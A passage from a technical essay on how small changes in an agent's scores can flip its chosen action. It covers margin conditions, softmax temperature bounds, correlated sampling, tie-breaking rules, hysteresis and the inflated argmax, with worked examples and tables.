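Suppose a warehouse robot finds two equally short routes on 30% of its trips, and on the rest the best route scores at least 1 point more than any other. Farahmand's condition then holds with c = 1 for any ζ, however large. An update with ε below 0.5 causes no loss in score, yet could change the route on 30% of trips, however small ε is.

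Hu and colleagues define the margin as the distance from the best value to the highest value below it. If two actions tie for first and a third is far behind, the margin is therefore large. This definition works for bounding loss, but it doesn't reveal ties for first, which matter for predicting which action the agent will take.

A bound on behaviour therefore needs a stronger assumption than a bound on loss. One option is to count ties as margins of zero, as the condition at the start of this section does. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* also uses this form and points out how strict it is. If ζ is positive, c·t^ζ goes to zero as t does, so exact ties must have probability zero. In a task with a finite number of situations, each with positive probability, no situation can have a tie.

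It may be more realistic to allow ties and count them separately. If they make up a share τ of situations, and the positive margins satisfy Farahmand's version of the condition, then

flip rate ≤ τ + c(2ε)^ζ.

For the warehouse robot, τ is 0.3, and making the update smaller does nothing to reduce that term.

Farahmand's condition concerns gaps between true values, but when two versions of an agent are compared, a flip depends on the margins in the old version's scores. The V-learning paper shows how to derive a bound on those margins from the condition. If the old scores are all within δ of the true values, their margins are at most 2ε in no more than a fraction τ + c(2ε + 2δ)^ζ of situations. With no ties, c = 1, ζ = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the limit on the flip rate rises from 2% to 12%. Measuring the old version's margins directly avoids the extra 2δ.

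Some training methods are designed to give little weight to near-ties. Farahmand and colleagues train a policy by penalising each wrong choice in proportion to the estimated action gap, which focuses training on decisions where mistakes lose the most value. This makes sense for an agent that only needs to earn a high score. However, the penalty is zero at an exact tie, so this part of the training does nothing to make the policy keep choosing the same action.

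### Bounds on the average score change

Limiting the change in every score is often impossible. PLATE, for instance, measures drift as an average over inputs. An average change of 0.01 could mean a change of 0.1 on a tenth of the inputs and none on the rest, and that tenth might include most of the near-ties.

We can still bound the flip rate by picking a cut-off t. A flip requires either a margin of at most t or a score change of at least t/2. If the largest score change in each situation averages ε̄ across situations, changes of t/2 or more can occur in at most 2ε̄/t of them. So

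flip rate ≤ c·t^ζ + 2ε̄/t.

With c = 1, ζ = 1 and ε̄ = 0.01, the best cut-off is about 0.14, and the flip rate is at most 28%. The bound was 2% when every score could change by at most 0.01.

Much of this difference is real. Suppose the margins are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an update changes scores only where the margin is below 0.2. There, it moves each of the top two scores towards the other by just over half the margin, which reverses their order. Averaged over all situations, each of these scores changes by about 0.01, but 20% of choices flip. The next table compares the worst cases for three kinds of limit, using the same spread of margins and measuring the loss by the old scores.

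| What is limited to 0.01 | Largest flip rate | Largest average loss per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average score change | 20% | 0.02 |
| Root-mean-square score change | 11% | 0.006 |
| Every score change | 2% | 0.0002 |

Farahmand's theorem also has a version for averages. It replaces the exponent 1 + ζ with p(1 + ζ)/(p + ζ), where p is 1 for the ordinary average and 2 for the root mean square. When p is 1, the exponent is 1 for every ζ, so the margin condition doesn't improve the bound on loss. The loss of 0.02 in the top row of the table is what we would get with no margin condition.

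Audibert and Tsybakov found that bounds based on average error understate how fast their classifiers learn, and obtained tighter bounds by controlling the error at each point. Hu and colleagues take the same approach, assuming that in any given situation, a large error is very unlikely over the random draw of training data. Errors then rarely concentrate on the near-ties, so the loss keeps the full exponent of 1 + ζ. The assumption is reasonable for sampling error, but an update designed to alter close decisions would violate it.

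### Continuous actions

Some agents choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how much fuel to order or how far to turn a wheel. Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2026) point out in *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* that action gaps almost always vanish in this setting. If the score varies continuously with the action, ordering 100.01 litres scores almost the same as ordering 100. Most changes in the scores move the choice slightly, so it makes more sense to ask how far it moves than whether it flips.

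Wang and colleagues replace the margin with a *growth condition*. An action at distance d from the nearest best action must score at least g·d^p below the best, where g describes how steeply the score falls away in that situation. With p = 2, the score has a rounded peak. If every estimated score is within ε of the truth, the chosen action is at most 2ε worse than the best, so g·d^p ≤ 2ε and

d ≤ (2ε/g)^(1/p).

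For p = 2, g = 1 and ε = 0.01, the chosen action can be up to 0.14 from the best one. Making ε a hundred times smaller reduces this distance only tenfold.

A stronger result holds if neighbouring actions have similar errors because, as with the span, raising all the nearby scores together doesn't move the peak. Suppose the errors at two actions differ by at most L times the distance between them. With p = 2, the chosen action is then at most L/g from the best one, and the loss is at most L²/g. For L = 0.01 and g = 1, these limits are 0.01 and 0.0001.

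A counterpart of the margin condition limits how often the peak is nearly flat by requiring P(g ≤ t) ≤ M·t^(1/m) for constants M and m. The chosen action can then be more than r away from the best one in at most a fraction M(2ε/r^p)^(1/m) of situations. With M = m = 1, p = 2 and ε = 0.01, the action is off by more than 0.5 in at most 8% of situations.

From these conditions, Wang and colleagues derive the fastest rate at which any method can be guaranteed to reduce the loss as the number of data points, n, grows. If the error in the scores shrinks as 1/√n and varies smoothly across actions, the loss shrinks faster than 1/√n. They show that models of inventory control and service allocation have this smoothness.

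Exact ties are also a problem under the growth condition, because it limits only the distance to the *nearest* best action, and there may be several. If ordering no fuel and filling the tank are equally good, a tiny change in the scores can switch the agent from one to the other.

### What makes margins small

Having many options can make margins small. Suppose n options get independent scores drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The scores divide the interval into n + 1 pieces with the same expected length, so the margin, which is the piece between the two highest scores, has expected size 1/(n + 1). The probability that the margin is at most t is 1 − (1 − t)^n, or roughly nt when nt is small. Adding options therefore leaves ζ at 1 but raises c in proportion to n.

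| Number of options | Expected margin | Chance of a margin of 0.02 or less |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 4% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 18% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 87% |

These figures depend on the uniform distribution, which puts more scores just below 1 as n grows. If the scores follow an exponential distribution, where a few options score far above the rest, the expected margin stays the same however many options there are. In a language model, most tokens are far less likely than the top one, so the number of tokens with probabilities near the top affects the margin more than the size of the vocabulary does.

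Margins also shrink when an agent acts at very short intervals. Suppose a robot's controller picks a motor command fifty times a second instead of ten. Each command lasts a fifth as long, so one bad command followed by good ones does about a fifth of the harm. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier prove a general version of this in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (2019), building on an observation by Baird in 1994. In a time step of length h, the agent's reward and the change in its situation are both proportional to h, so the values of different actions can differ only by an amount of order h. In the limit of continuous time, all actions have the same value, and the scores contain no information about which is best.

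If the error in the scores doesn't shrink with the time step h, it eventually exceeds the gaps between them, and the agent is likely to rank the actions wrongly. Tallec and colleagues found that two standard learning methods, DQN and DDPG, broke down when the time steps were short. If every margin shrinks in proportion to h, the constant c in the margin condition grows to c/h^ζ. With ζ = 1 and steps a tenth as long, the earlier 2% limit on the flip rate becomes 20% for the same ε.

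Some agents estimate the whole distribution of future reward for each action instead of just its average. Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues (2024), in *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, prove that these distributions also become indistinguishable as the time step h shrinks, but that the distance between them can fall as slowly as √h. At that rate, making the steps a hundred times shorter would reduce the distance between distributions tenfold, while the gap between averages would fall a hundredfold. The slower decline doesn't help an agent that ranks actions by their averages. *A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm from Discrete-Time Off-Policy Data with End-to-End Guarantees* (2026) describes the same vanishing differences in agents that learn from recorded single steps, and looks for scores that keep their scale as the steps get shorter.

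Shorter time steps make flips more likely, and each flip loses less reward. But an agent that acts ten times as often can repeat a bad choice ten times as often, so if it keeps making the same mistake, it loses about as much reward per second as before.

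## Choosing at random: how softmax temperature limits sensitivity

A margin condition depends on the situations an agent meets, which engineers often can't change, but they can change the rule that turns scores into actions. *Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games under Model Mismatches* (2026), a paper on games among very many players, gives two standard ways to stop small changes from causing jumps in behaviour. One is to assume that a single action is best by a clear gap. The other is to replace argmax with a softmax policy, whose choice probabilities don't jump at a tie. Limiting how much the scores change therefore limits how much those probabilities change, whatever the margin.

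### A bound that needs no margin

An update that changes option a's score by d(a) multiplies that option's softmax weight, exp(s(a)/T), by exp(d(a)/T). Take all the options whose probability rises, and let P be their combined probability before the update and Q afterwards. The total variation distance between the two policies is Q − P. The update multiplies the weight of these options by at most exp(largest change/T), and the weight of the others by at least exp(smallest change/T). The odds of choosing one of the rising options therefore grow by at most a factor of exp(span/T):

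Q/(1 − Q) ≤ exp(span/T) · P/(1 − P).

For a given factor, Q − P is largest when P and Q lie equally far below and above one half. The difference is then tanh(span/4T), where tanh is a function that almost equals its input near zero and levels off at 1. Since tanh(x) is never more than x, and the span is never more than 2ε,

total variation distance ≤ tanh(span/4T) ≤ ε/(2T).

Wu and Xu prove this bound for any number of options. Two options can reach it if the runner-up starts half a span behind the leader and finishes half a span ahead. This happened in the route planner's first update, where road A led by 0.002 and the span was 0.004. At T = 0.001, A's probability fell from about 88% to 12%, a drop of about 0.76, which is tanh(1).

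Wu and Xu also bound the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between old and new probabilities. Their proof moves the scores gradually from the old values to the new ones. The divergence builds up at a rate that depends on the variance of d(a)/T, and numbers within a range r can't have a variance above r²/4. Adding up the contributions gives

KL divergence ≤ span²/(8T²) ≤ ε²/(2T²).

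When the score changes are half as large, the ε/(2T) limit on total variation distance also halves, but the limit on KL divergence falls to a quarter. Behaviour can therefore change noticeably even when the KL divergence is small.

No option's probability can change by more than a factor of exp(span/T), either. This matters for rare actions because a total variation distance of 0.05 alone would allow an action the old version never took to make up 5% of choices. With a span of 0.2 and T = 1, the factor is 1.22, so an action with a probability of one in a million can't rise above about 1.2 in a million.

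A function's *Lipschitz constant* is the largest possible ratio between the change in its output and the change in its input. Argmax has no finite one, because it can jump after an arbitrarily small change. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that softmax has a constant of 1/(2T), which is 1/2 at T = 1. This holds for a whole family of ways of measuring change, provided that the same one is used for the scores and the probabilities. If the measure is the largest change in any single entry, no option's probability moves by more than ε/(2T). The total variation bound implies this case, since it covers every set of options, including sets of one. Many earlier papers had assumed a constant of 1, and one had reported 1/4. Nair shows that 1/2 is the smallest constant that works, and reports measuring a ratio of 1.9996 in a simulated pole-balancing task where the limit was 2.

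### How the jump returns at low temperatures

With ε = 0.1 and a span of 0.2, in the worst case the higher-scoring action starts 0.1 above the only other action and ends 0.1 below it.

| Temperature T | Leader's probability before | Leader's probability after | Total variation distance | ε/(2T) | KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.46 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
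| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 0.9999 | 5 | 50 |

At T = 0.01, the update reverses almost every choice. The simple limit ε/(2T) is above 1 there, so it doesn't restrict the total variation distance, which can never exceed 1.

Suppose two roads tie and one gains x points. The probability of choosing it rises from 50% to 1/(1 + exp(−x/T)), reaching 99.3% when x is 5T. That takes a gain of 5 points at T = 1, but only 0.05 at T = 0.01. The probability rises continuously at every positive temperature, but the rise gets steeper as T falls. In the limit as T approaches 0, any gain raises the probability from 50% to 100%, which is the jump that Xu described for argmax.

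The effect of a softmax temperature depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by 100 has the same effect on the policy as dividing the temperature by 100. If further training enlarges a model's scores, its choices become more sensitive to small relative changes, even at the same temperature.

The bound covers the worst margin, so it can greatly overstate the change at other margins. If road A scores 0.9 and road B scores 0.1, an update with a span of 0.2 can raise B's probability at T = 0.1 from 0.03% to only 0.25%, although the bound allows a change of 46 percentage points. The slope of a probability p with respect to its own score is p(1 − p)/T, which is close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in repeated runs of unchanged language models: token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied significantly,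 while those near 0 or 1 varied much less.

Lowering the temperature makes the agent's choices more sensitive, but not its estimate of how well it can do. With softmax, the counterpart of the top score is T·ln(Σ exp(s(a)/T)), sometimes called the soft maximum. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) points out that, at any temperature, the soft maximum changes by no more than the largest change in any score. Temperature affects sensitivity only when the scores are converted to choice probabilities. For an agent that plans with the soft maximum, the earlier limit of ε/(1 − γ) on changes in action values still holds, where ε is now the largest change in any reward. Its choice probabilities in any situation therefore change by at most ε/(2T(1 − γ)).

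### The cost in expected score

A softmax policy sometimes picks an option that it scores below the best. To find the average loss, let Z be the sum of all the weights exp(s(a)/T). Since p(a) = exp(s(a)/T)/Z, each score equals T·ln Z + T·ln p(a). Averaging over the agent's choices gives

expected score = T·ln Z − T·H,

where H, the *entropy*, is the average of −ln p(a) and measures how random the choice is. Z includes the top option's weight, so T·ln Z is at least the top score. With n options, H is at most ln(n). The expected score is therefore at most T·ln(n) below the top score.

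With ten options, this limit on the expected loss is 2.3 at T = 1, 0.23 at T = 0.1 and 0.023 at T = 0.01. Keeping the total variation distance below v requires a temperature of about ε/(2v), so the expected loss can be as large as ε·ln(n)/(2v). Halving v doubles this limit.

A softmax policy with T = δ/ln(n) loses at most δ of expected score. In *Optimal Approximation*, Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues (2020) prove that any rule with this guarantee must have a sensitivity of at least the order of ln(n)/δ, if ε measures the score changes and total variation distance measures the change in probabilities. Softmax is therefore within a constant factor of the best possible rule, and no other way of randomising can avoid the trade-off between expected score and sensitivity.

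### Is the cost worth paying?

If the scores capture everything that matters, there is little reason to give up expected score for lower sensitivity. Suppose one of ten options scores 1 and the others score 0. At T = 1, a softmax policy chooses the best option only 23% of the time and loses 0.77 of expected score on every decision. Argmax loses nothing here. Even at a near-tie, where score changes of up to 0.1 can flip its choice, the flip loses at most 0.2. At T = 0.1, softmax chooses the best option 99.96% of the time, but the limit on the total variation distance rises to 0.46, which guarantees little.

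Softmax is more useful when the score omits something important. A flip under argmax can do any amount of unscored harm. Wu and Xu show that if an outcome's worth lies between −R and R, its expected value under softmax changes by at most 2R times the total variation distance, and therefore by at most Rε/T. This holds whether or not the agent's scores include that worth. With ε = 0.1 and T = 1, an unscored penalty that ranges from 0 to 10 can rise by at most 0.5 in expectation.

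In a network of agents, randomness can also stop disturbances from spreading. In *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL*, Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a second agent's next state copies a first agent's action. The first agent passes on every disturbance if it always reacts sharply to changes in its own state, but if its choice probabilities change by at most α, the effect on the second agent is also at most α. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest finding a temperature high enough that disturbances die out, then either accepting the loss in reward or lowering the temperature in stages.

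In *Tracking Drift*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) give a different reason for randomness, which is that it helps an agent keep learning. An agent that has almost stopped trying alternatives is slow to find the new best policy when the environment changes, but experimenting is wasteful when the environment is stable. In their analysis, the ideal weight on randomness grows with the square root of the speed at which the best policy moves, so the weight should double if the best policy moves four times as fast.

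However, softmax limits only how much unscored harm can increase, and the harm can be high from the start. In a version of Leike and colleagues' test world where two routes tie on visible reward but one leaves a box stuck in a corner, a softmax agent takes the harmful route half the time, even before any update. An argmax agent that testers have seen take the harmless route does no damage until its choice flips. Softmax therefore replaces the risk of a sudden change with a steady rate of harm. This can be better if testers can measure the rate before release and it is low enough to accept, but half the time is far too high.

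Softmax also gives every action some probability, however bad the action is. An action that scores D below the best can have a probability of almost exp(−D/T). At T = 1 and D = 5, the agent could take that action about seven times in a thousand decisions, which may be tolerable for choosing words but not for controlling machinery. Many unlikely options can have a large combined probability. Wu and Xu's model scores 152,064 tokens, and if every other token scored 12 below the best one, the others would together receive 48% of the probability at T = 1.

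A sharp cut-off can exclude options that score too far below the best, but it brings back the jump. Suppose T = 1 and the agent excludes anything more than 2 points behind. When a second option's score rises past that cut-off, its probability jumps from zero to 12%.

Epasto and colleagues designed PLSoftMax, a rule that avoids this jump by reducing an option's probability gradually to zero. With two options, the higher-scoring one's probability rises linearly from one half at a tie to 1 at a lead of δ. The rule never picks an option more than δ below the best, and its total variation distance is still at most proportional to ε. But Epasto and colleagues prove that no rule with a strict exclusion, including PLSoftMax, can limit the KL divergence in the same way. When an excluded option becomes available, its probability rises from zero, which is an infinite proportional increase. A designer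 must therefore choose between ruling out bad actions entirely and limiting how many times more likely a rare action can become.

### Similar probabilities and identical actions

Two versions with almost the same choice probabilities can choose different actions most of the time. If a policy gives two roads 50% each, two independent draws from it differ half the time, even though the policy hasn't changed. With ten equally likely options, two draws differ 90% of the time. A regression test that compares single answers would count these differences as flips.

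If both versions use the same random numbers, most of these differences disappear. With two options, one number u drawn evenly between 0 and 1 is enough, as *Communication for Generating Correlation* (2019) explains. Each version takes road A if u is at most its probability for A. In the example at T = 0.1, A's probability falls from 73.1% to 26.9%, so the two versions differ only when u lies between those values, which happens 46% of the time. This equals the total variation distance, and no method can make the versions differ less often, because if they choose differently a fraction x of the time, their probabilities for any set of options can't differ by more than x.

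With more options, sharing one random number u can produce very different choices from similar probabilities. A common sampling method lays the probabilities end to end and picks the option where u falls. Suppose 100 options have a probability of 1% each, and an update moves the last option's 1% to the first. The total variation distance is only 0.01, but every boundary in between shifts by 0.01, so the two versions choose different options 99% of the time. Reusing the random seed therefore doesn't guarantee similar choices unless the sampling method is suitable.

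The *Gumbel method* avoids this problem by using a separate random number u(a) for each option. The agent turns it into noise, g(a) = −ln(−ln u(a)), and takes the option with the highest value of s(a) + T·g(a). This produces exactly the softmax probabilities. To compare two versions, an engineer gives both of them the same noise. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, prove that

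P(different actions) ≤ 2·TV/(1 + TV),

where TV is the total variation distance between the two policies.

Their proof starts with a single option j, which has old probability p(j) and new probability q(j). They use the properties of the noise to show that both versions choose j with probability at least min(p(j), q(j)) divided by the sum of max(p(i), q(i)) over all options i. They then add these lower bounds over every j. The smaller probabilities add up to 1 − TV and the larger ones to 1 + TV, so the versions agree with probability at least (1 − TV)/(1 + TV).

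Combining this with the tanh bound gives a limit in terms of the scores:

P(different actions) ≤ 1 − exp(−span/2T) ≤ ε/T.

With a span of 0.2, the versions choose different actions at most 9.5% of the time at T = 1 and at most 63% at T = 0.1. With two options, the chance that they differ equals the total variation distance, which is at most 5% at T = 1 and 46% at T = 0.1. Daliri and colleagues also found that for the token probabilities of real language models, the rate of disagreement under the Gumbel method is often close to the total variation distance.

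In *The Optimality of Correlated Sampling*, Bavarian, Ghazi and colleagues (2016) prove that if each version samples without knowing the other's probabilities, no method can guarantee a chance of differing below 2·TV/(1 + TV). Daliri and colleagues illustrate the reason with three policies. One chooses evenly between A and B, one between A and C, and one between B and C. Any two of them have a total variation distance (TV) of one half. No option is available to all three policies, so at most one pair can agree in any draw. At least one pair must therefore agree no more than a third of the time and differ at least two thirds of the time, which matches the formula for a TV of one half.

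If the new version is given the old version's choice and probabilities, it can reduce the probability of disagreement to exactly TV. It keeps the old choice a with probability min(1, q(a)/p(a)), and otherwise draws from the options whose probability has risen, in proportion to the rise. This requires running the old version for every decision. It also makes the new version's actions depend on which old version it is paired with, even if its own probabilities stay the same. The Gumbel method needs only the shared random numbers.

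Researchers also use shared randomness to make data analysis repeatable. *Stability is Stable* (2023) shows how it can convert a method that has similar output distributions on different samples of data into one that usually gives the same output on each. For an agent that makes a series of decisions, however, the guarantee applies to each decision only while both versions of the agent face the same situation, and one different action may lead them into different situations.

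The Gumbel method also connects softmax with margins. Once the noise is fixed, the agent is following argmax on noisy scores, so a tiny change can still flip its choice. But the noise makes near-ties rare. An option with probability p beats every other option by more than t with probability p/(p + (1 − p)·exp(t/T)), which is at least p·exp(−t/T). Adding this up over the options gives

P(noisy margin ≤ t) ≤ 1 − exp(−t/T) ≤ t/T.

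This is a margin condition with ζ = 1 and c = 1/T, and it holds for any scores, including exact ties. The probability is over the random noise, so the condition holds in every situation, not just on average across situations. As T falls, c grows and the guarantee weakens. At T = 0 there is no noise, and whether the agent's action flips depends on its own margins.

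## Tie-breaking rules and what they can and cannot fix

An agent that always takes the highest-scoring option needs a rule for choosing between options with equal scores. Every such agent has one, even if nobody chose it deliberately. Often the rule is to take the first option in the list. Tiny score changes flip the agent's choice only when the top options are nearly tied, but no tie-breaking rule can prevent these flips, and neither can any other rule that always selects exactly one option.

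### Why every rule has a jump somewhere

If a rule picks exactly one option for every possible list of scores, and doesn't always pick the same one, then arbitrarily small changes in the scores can flip its choice. There must be two lists, p and q, for which the rule picks different options. Its choice at the midpoint of the straight line between them can't match both, so at least one half of the line has different choices at its ends. That half can be halved again in the same way. After 20 halvings, the two ends are about a million times closer together than p and q were, and the rule still picks different options at them. Further halvings bring the ends within any distance ε > 0, however small.

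The proof holds however the tie-breaking rule works, so a cleverer rule doesn't help. Suppose the planner takes a third road, C, whenever A and B score within 0.01 of each other. A tiny change at an exact tie no longer affects the choice, but there are now two switching points instead of one. The planner switches from A to C when A's lead falls to 0.01, and from C to B when B's lead passes 0.01.

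The same problem remains even though computers store scores with a limited number of digits, so the scores aren't strictly continuous. If we move from p to q by changing one score at a time, by the smallest possible step, at least one step must change the choice.

An agent can avoid the jump only by breaking one of the assumptions. It can always choose the same option, which makes the scores pointless. It can choose at random with probabilities that change gradually with the scores, as softmax does. Or it can return more than one option.

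### Buridan's principle

In a related result, Lamport (1984) concludes in *Buridan's Principle* that no mechanism can turn a continuous input into a discrete decision within a guaranteed time. The name comes from an old puzzle about an ass that stands halfway between two bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. Lamport puts the bales at positions 0 and 1 and lets the ass start at either bale or anywhere between them. An ass that starts at a bale is still there after t seconds. If the position after t seconds depends continuously on the starting point, some starting points must leave the ass between the bales for any t, including one long enough for it to starve.

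The halving argument shows that if an agent always answers, its answers must jump. Lamport assumes that physical mechanisms can't jump and concludes that they must therefore sometimes fail to answer in time.

A default for hard cases, which people often suggest, still requires a discrete decision about which cases are too hard. A driver could stop whenever it's too hard to tell whether there is time to cross ahead of a train, but would still have to decide whether it's too hard to tell. Random noise doesn't help either. Vibrations will knock a carefully balanced ball off a knife edge, but if the ball starts in a random position, they are as likely to keep it from falling as to make it fall.

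Computer engineers ran into this problem in circuits that read a signal from another device. If zero volts means 0 and five volts means 1, a circuit that reads the wire while the voltage is changing may get 2.5 volts, which some parts of the machine will treat as 0 and others as 1. In a well-designed circuit, the chance that it still hasn't settled on 0 or 1 falls exponentially with the waiting time, so engineers solve the problem in practice by waiting slightly longer.

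An agent that compares scores already in memory rarely has this delay, because each stored digit has settled at a clear 0 or 1 before the comparison starts. The comparison finishes on time, but a small change in a score can flip the chosen action. The delay can still occur where sensor readings enter the machine. Lamport admits that no experiment could show that a decision takes unbounded time, and he treats the principle as a warning that some decisions may take much longer than expected.

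### Fixed order, random choice and keeping the current action

A tie-breaking rule can't remove the jump, but it does affect how often an agent runs into it.

With a *fixed order*, the first tied option in the list wins. The agent makes the same choice whenever the scores are the same, which makes testing easy. But any increase in the score of a tied option further down the list flips the choice, and so does a software update that reorders the list so that a different tied option comes first. With *random choice*, the order of the list doesn't matter, but, as with softmax, an unchanged agent can choose differently on two runs.

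A third rule keeps the current action unless another action scores higher by more than some amount h. Engineers call this *hysteresis*, and thermostats use it to avoid switching the heating on and off every few seconds. The table shows a planner that chooses between two roads each day, with h = 0.005. No score changes by more than 0.002 from one day to the next.

| Day | A's score minus B's | Argmax | Keep current road (h = 0.005) |
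|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.002 | A | A |
| 2 | −0.001 | B | A |
| 3 | +0.001 | A | A |
| 4 | −0.003 | B | A |
| 5 | −0.006 | B | B |
| 6 | −0.002 | B | B |
| 7 | +0.002 | A | B |
| 8 | +0.001 | A | B |

Argmax switches roads four times, and the planner with hysteresis switches once. That planner moves to B only when B leads by more than h, and returns to A only when A leads by more than h, so the difference between the scores must change by more than 2h before it switches back. Each update changes the difference by at most 2ε, so switching back takes more than h/ε updates. With h = 0.01 and ε = 0.002, it takes at least six.

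The drawback is that the planner sometimes takes a road that scores up to h below the best. If the scores are accurate long-run values and the discount factor is 0.99, choosing a road that scores 0.005 below the best at every step can reduce the total discounted return by up to 0.5.

The other drawback is that the scores alone no longer determine the choice. A leads by 0.001 on both day 3 and day 8, but the planner takes A on day 3 and B on day 8. A fresh copy started on day 8 will take A while the live planner takes B, although the two have identical scores. A restart that clears the planner's memory can therefore change its behaviour. A fair comparison between two versions has to start both with the same current action.

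Even then, the choice jumps at a lead of h instead of zero. A planner on road A stays there when B leads by 0.005 and switches when B leads by slightly more. This can still be an improvement, because exact ties are common in some tasks and leads of exactly h usually aren't. The earlier warehouse robot, for example, has exact ties on 30% of trips. If it stores the route it took last time and h is at least 2ε, an update can't flip its choices on those trips. The robot could get the same protection without memory by always favouring the first route on its list by h, but it would then switch back and forth whenever the other route's lead hovered around h.

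Keeping the current action in a tie also stops some learning algorithms from running forever. *Policy iteration* calculates how good the current policy is, switches to the actions that look best according to that calculation, and repeats until nothing changes. *Dynamic Programming*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, notes that policy iteration may never end if it keeps switching between equally good policies. It does end if it changes an action only when another is strictly better.

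### The gambler's problem

The same chapter contains an exercise in which the tie-breaking rule alone changes the answer. A gambler bets on coin flips and wants to reach $100 before running out of money. Each stake is a whole number of dollars, no more than the gambler has or still needs to reach $100. The coin comes up heads 40% of the time, and the gambler wins the stake on heads and loses it on tails. The score of a stake is the probability of eventually reaching $100.

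Suppose the gambler has $51. Staking the maximum, $49, wins outright 40% of the time and otherwise leaves $2. The gambler's best move is then to stake both dollars, which gives a 40% chance of having $4. If w is the probability of reaching $100 from $4, the overall chance is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 × w.

Now suppose the gambler stakes $1 instead. Heads leaves the gambler with $52, and staking $48 from there wins with probability 0.4 and otherwise leaves $4. Tails leaves $50, and staking it all wins with probability 0.4. The overall chance of winning is 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6w) + 0.6 × 0.4, which also comes to 0.4 + 0.24w, so the $1 and $49 stakes tie exactly.

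Such ties occur at many levels of capital, so there are many best policies but only one best value function. *The Gambler's Problem and Beyond* (2019) gives an exact formula for that function. Weatherwax computed it once and then extracted policies from it in four ways. When the program tried stakes from smallest to largest and changed its choice only for a gain above 10⁻⁸, it produced the textbook's spiky policy. Accepting any gain produced a different policy. Reversing the order while still accepting any gain changed the policy again, and reversing it with the 10⁻⁸ threshold gave what Weatherwax calls a trivial policy. The largest possible stake is always among the best, so a program that tries it first and ignores tiny gains keeps it.

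The runs that accepted any gain are the most worrying. Tied stakes have equal value, so any gain the program found between them came from rounding errors in the last digits of its arithmetic, and different hardware could easily have produced a different policy.

A gambler who cares only about reaching $100 can use any of these policies, but the tied stakes differ in how long they make the game last. At $51, the $1 stake makes it last 0.4 flips longer on average than the larger one, if the gambler stakes the maximum from then on. A discount factor even slightly below 1 would break this tie in favour of the larger stake, because a later win would count for less.

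### Returning several options

Soloff, Barber and Willett avoid the jump from one answer to another by returning a set of options. Their *inflated argmax* includes an option if some list of scores, less than a tolerance r away from the actual scores, would make that option the winner by at least r/√2. The distance between two lists is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their scores.

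With two roads, this means returning both whenever the lead is below r/√2, which is about 0.035 when r is 0.05. As A's lead falls from 0.04 to −0.04, the answer goes from {A} to {A, B} to {B}. Soloff and colleagues prove that two lists of scores less than r apart always give sets with at least one option in common. They call this property *compatibility*.

A simpler rule that returns every option within r/√2 of the top score is also compatible. Soloff and colleagues prove that if a compatible rule treats all options alike and always includes the top-scoring option, it never returns a single option when the inflated argmax returns several. The inflated argmax can also return smaller sets than the simpler rule. If A and B tie and C is 0.03 behind, the simpler rule returns all three at r = 0.05, while the inflated argmax returns only A and B.

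Compatibility helps only if the scores move by less than r, so Soloff and colleagues combine it with *bagging*. This means training many copies of a model on random subsets of the data and averaging their scores. Each training example then influences only some of the copies, so removing it usually moves the average very little. For n training examples, L labels and subsets of size m, the share of examples whose removal could produce a set with no label in common with the original is at most

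δ = (1/r²) · (1 − 1/L)/(n − 1) · m/(n − m).

This holds for any learning method, any data and any input, if the average covers every possible subset. With 60,000 examples, 10 labels, subsets of half the data and r = 0.05, δ is 0.006, so for each input at most about 360 of the 60,000 examples could have that effect.

Soloff and colleagues tested the method with those settings on photographs of clothing, using 1,000 random subsets. They removed 500 training examples, one at a time, and checked the labels of 10,000 test pictures. The last column of the table gives the share of removals that produced a completely different answer for the most fragile picture.

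| Scores from | Selection rule | Correct single label | Average labels returned | Worst instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | Argmax | 87.9% | 1.000 | 100% |
| One network | Inflated argmax | 87.3% | 1.015 | 100% |
| Bagged networks | Argmax | 89.3% | 1.000 | 96.6% |
| Bagged networks | Inflated argmax | 88.6% | 1.018 | 0% |

Neither method works alone in the worst case. Bagging without the inflated argmax leaves some pictures so close to a tie that removing almost any training example changes their label. If the inflated argmax is used without bagging, a single network's scores can change too much for it to keep the output stable.

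Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026), in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, tested the combination of bagging and the inflated argmax on a task where consistency matters more, assigning causes of death from interviews with relatives. Bagging made unstable classifiers much more stable, but it could make stable ones worse. This is because the random choice of subsets adds noise that fades slowly as more copies are trained, and a program can train only a limited number. The inflated argmax reduced this problem.

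Edelhertz and colleagues also point out that the usual definition of stability is lenient, because it counts any two sets that share an option, such as {A, B} and {B, C}, as fully consistent. Dividing the number of shared options by the size of the smaller set gives these two a score of 1/2, and dividing by the number of distinct options across both sets gives 1/3. Even if every update is fully consistent under the usual definition, an agent can still change gradually, moving from {A} to {A, B} and then to {B}.

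Returning several options suits a doctor who can order another test. *Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax* (2024) applies the idea to scientists choosing between models, who can report more than one candidate. But a route planner has to send the van down one road. Whether a program or a dispatcher picks that road from the set, the full procedure selects a single option, so a small change in scores can again flip the choice.

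### Ties by design

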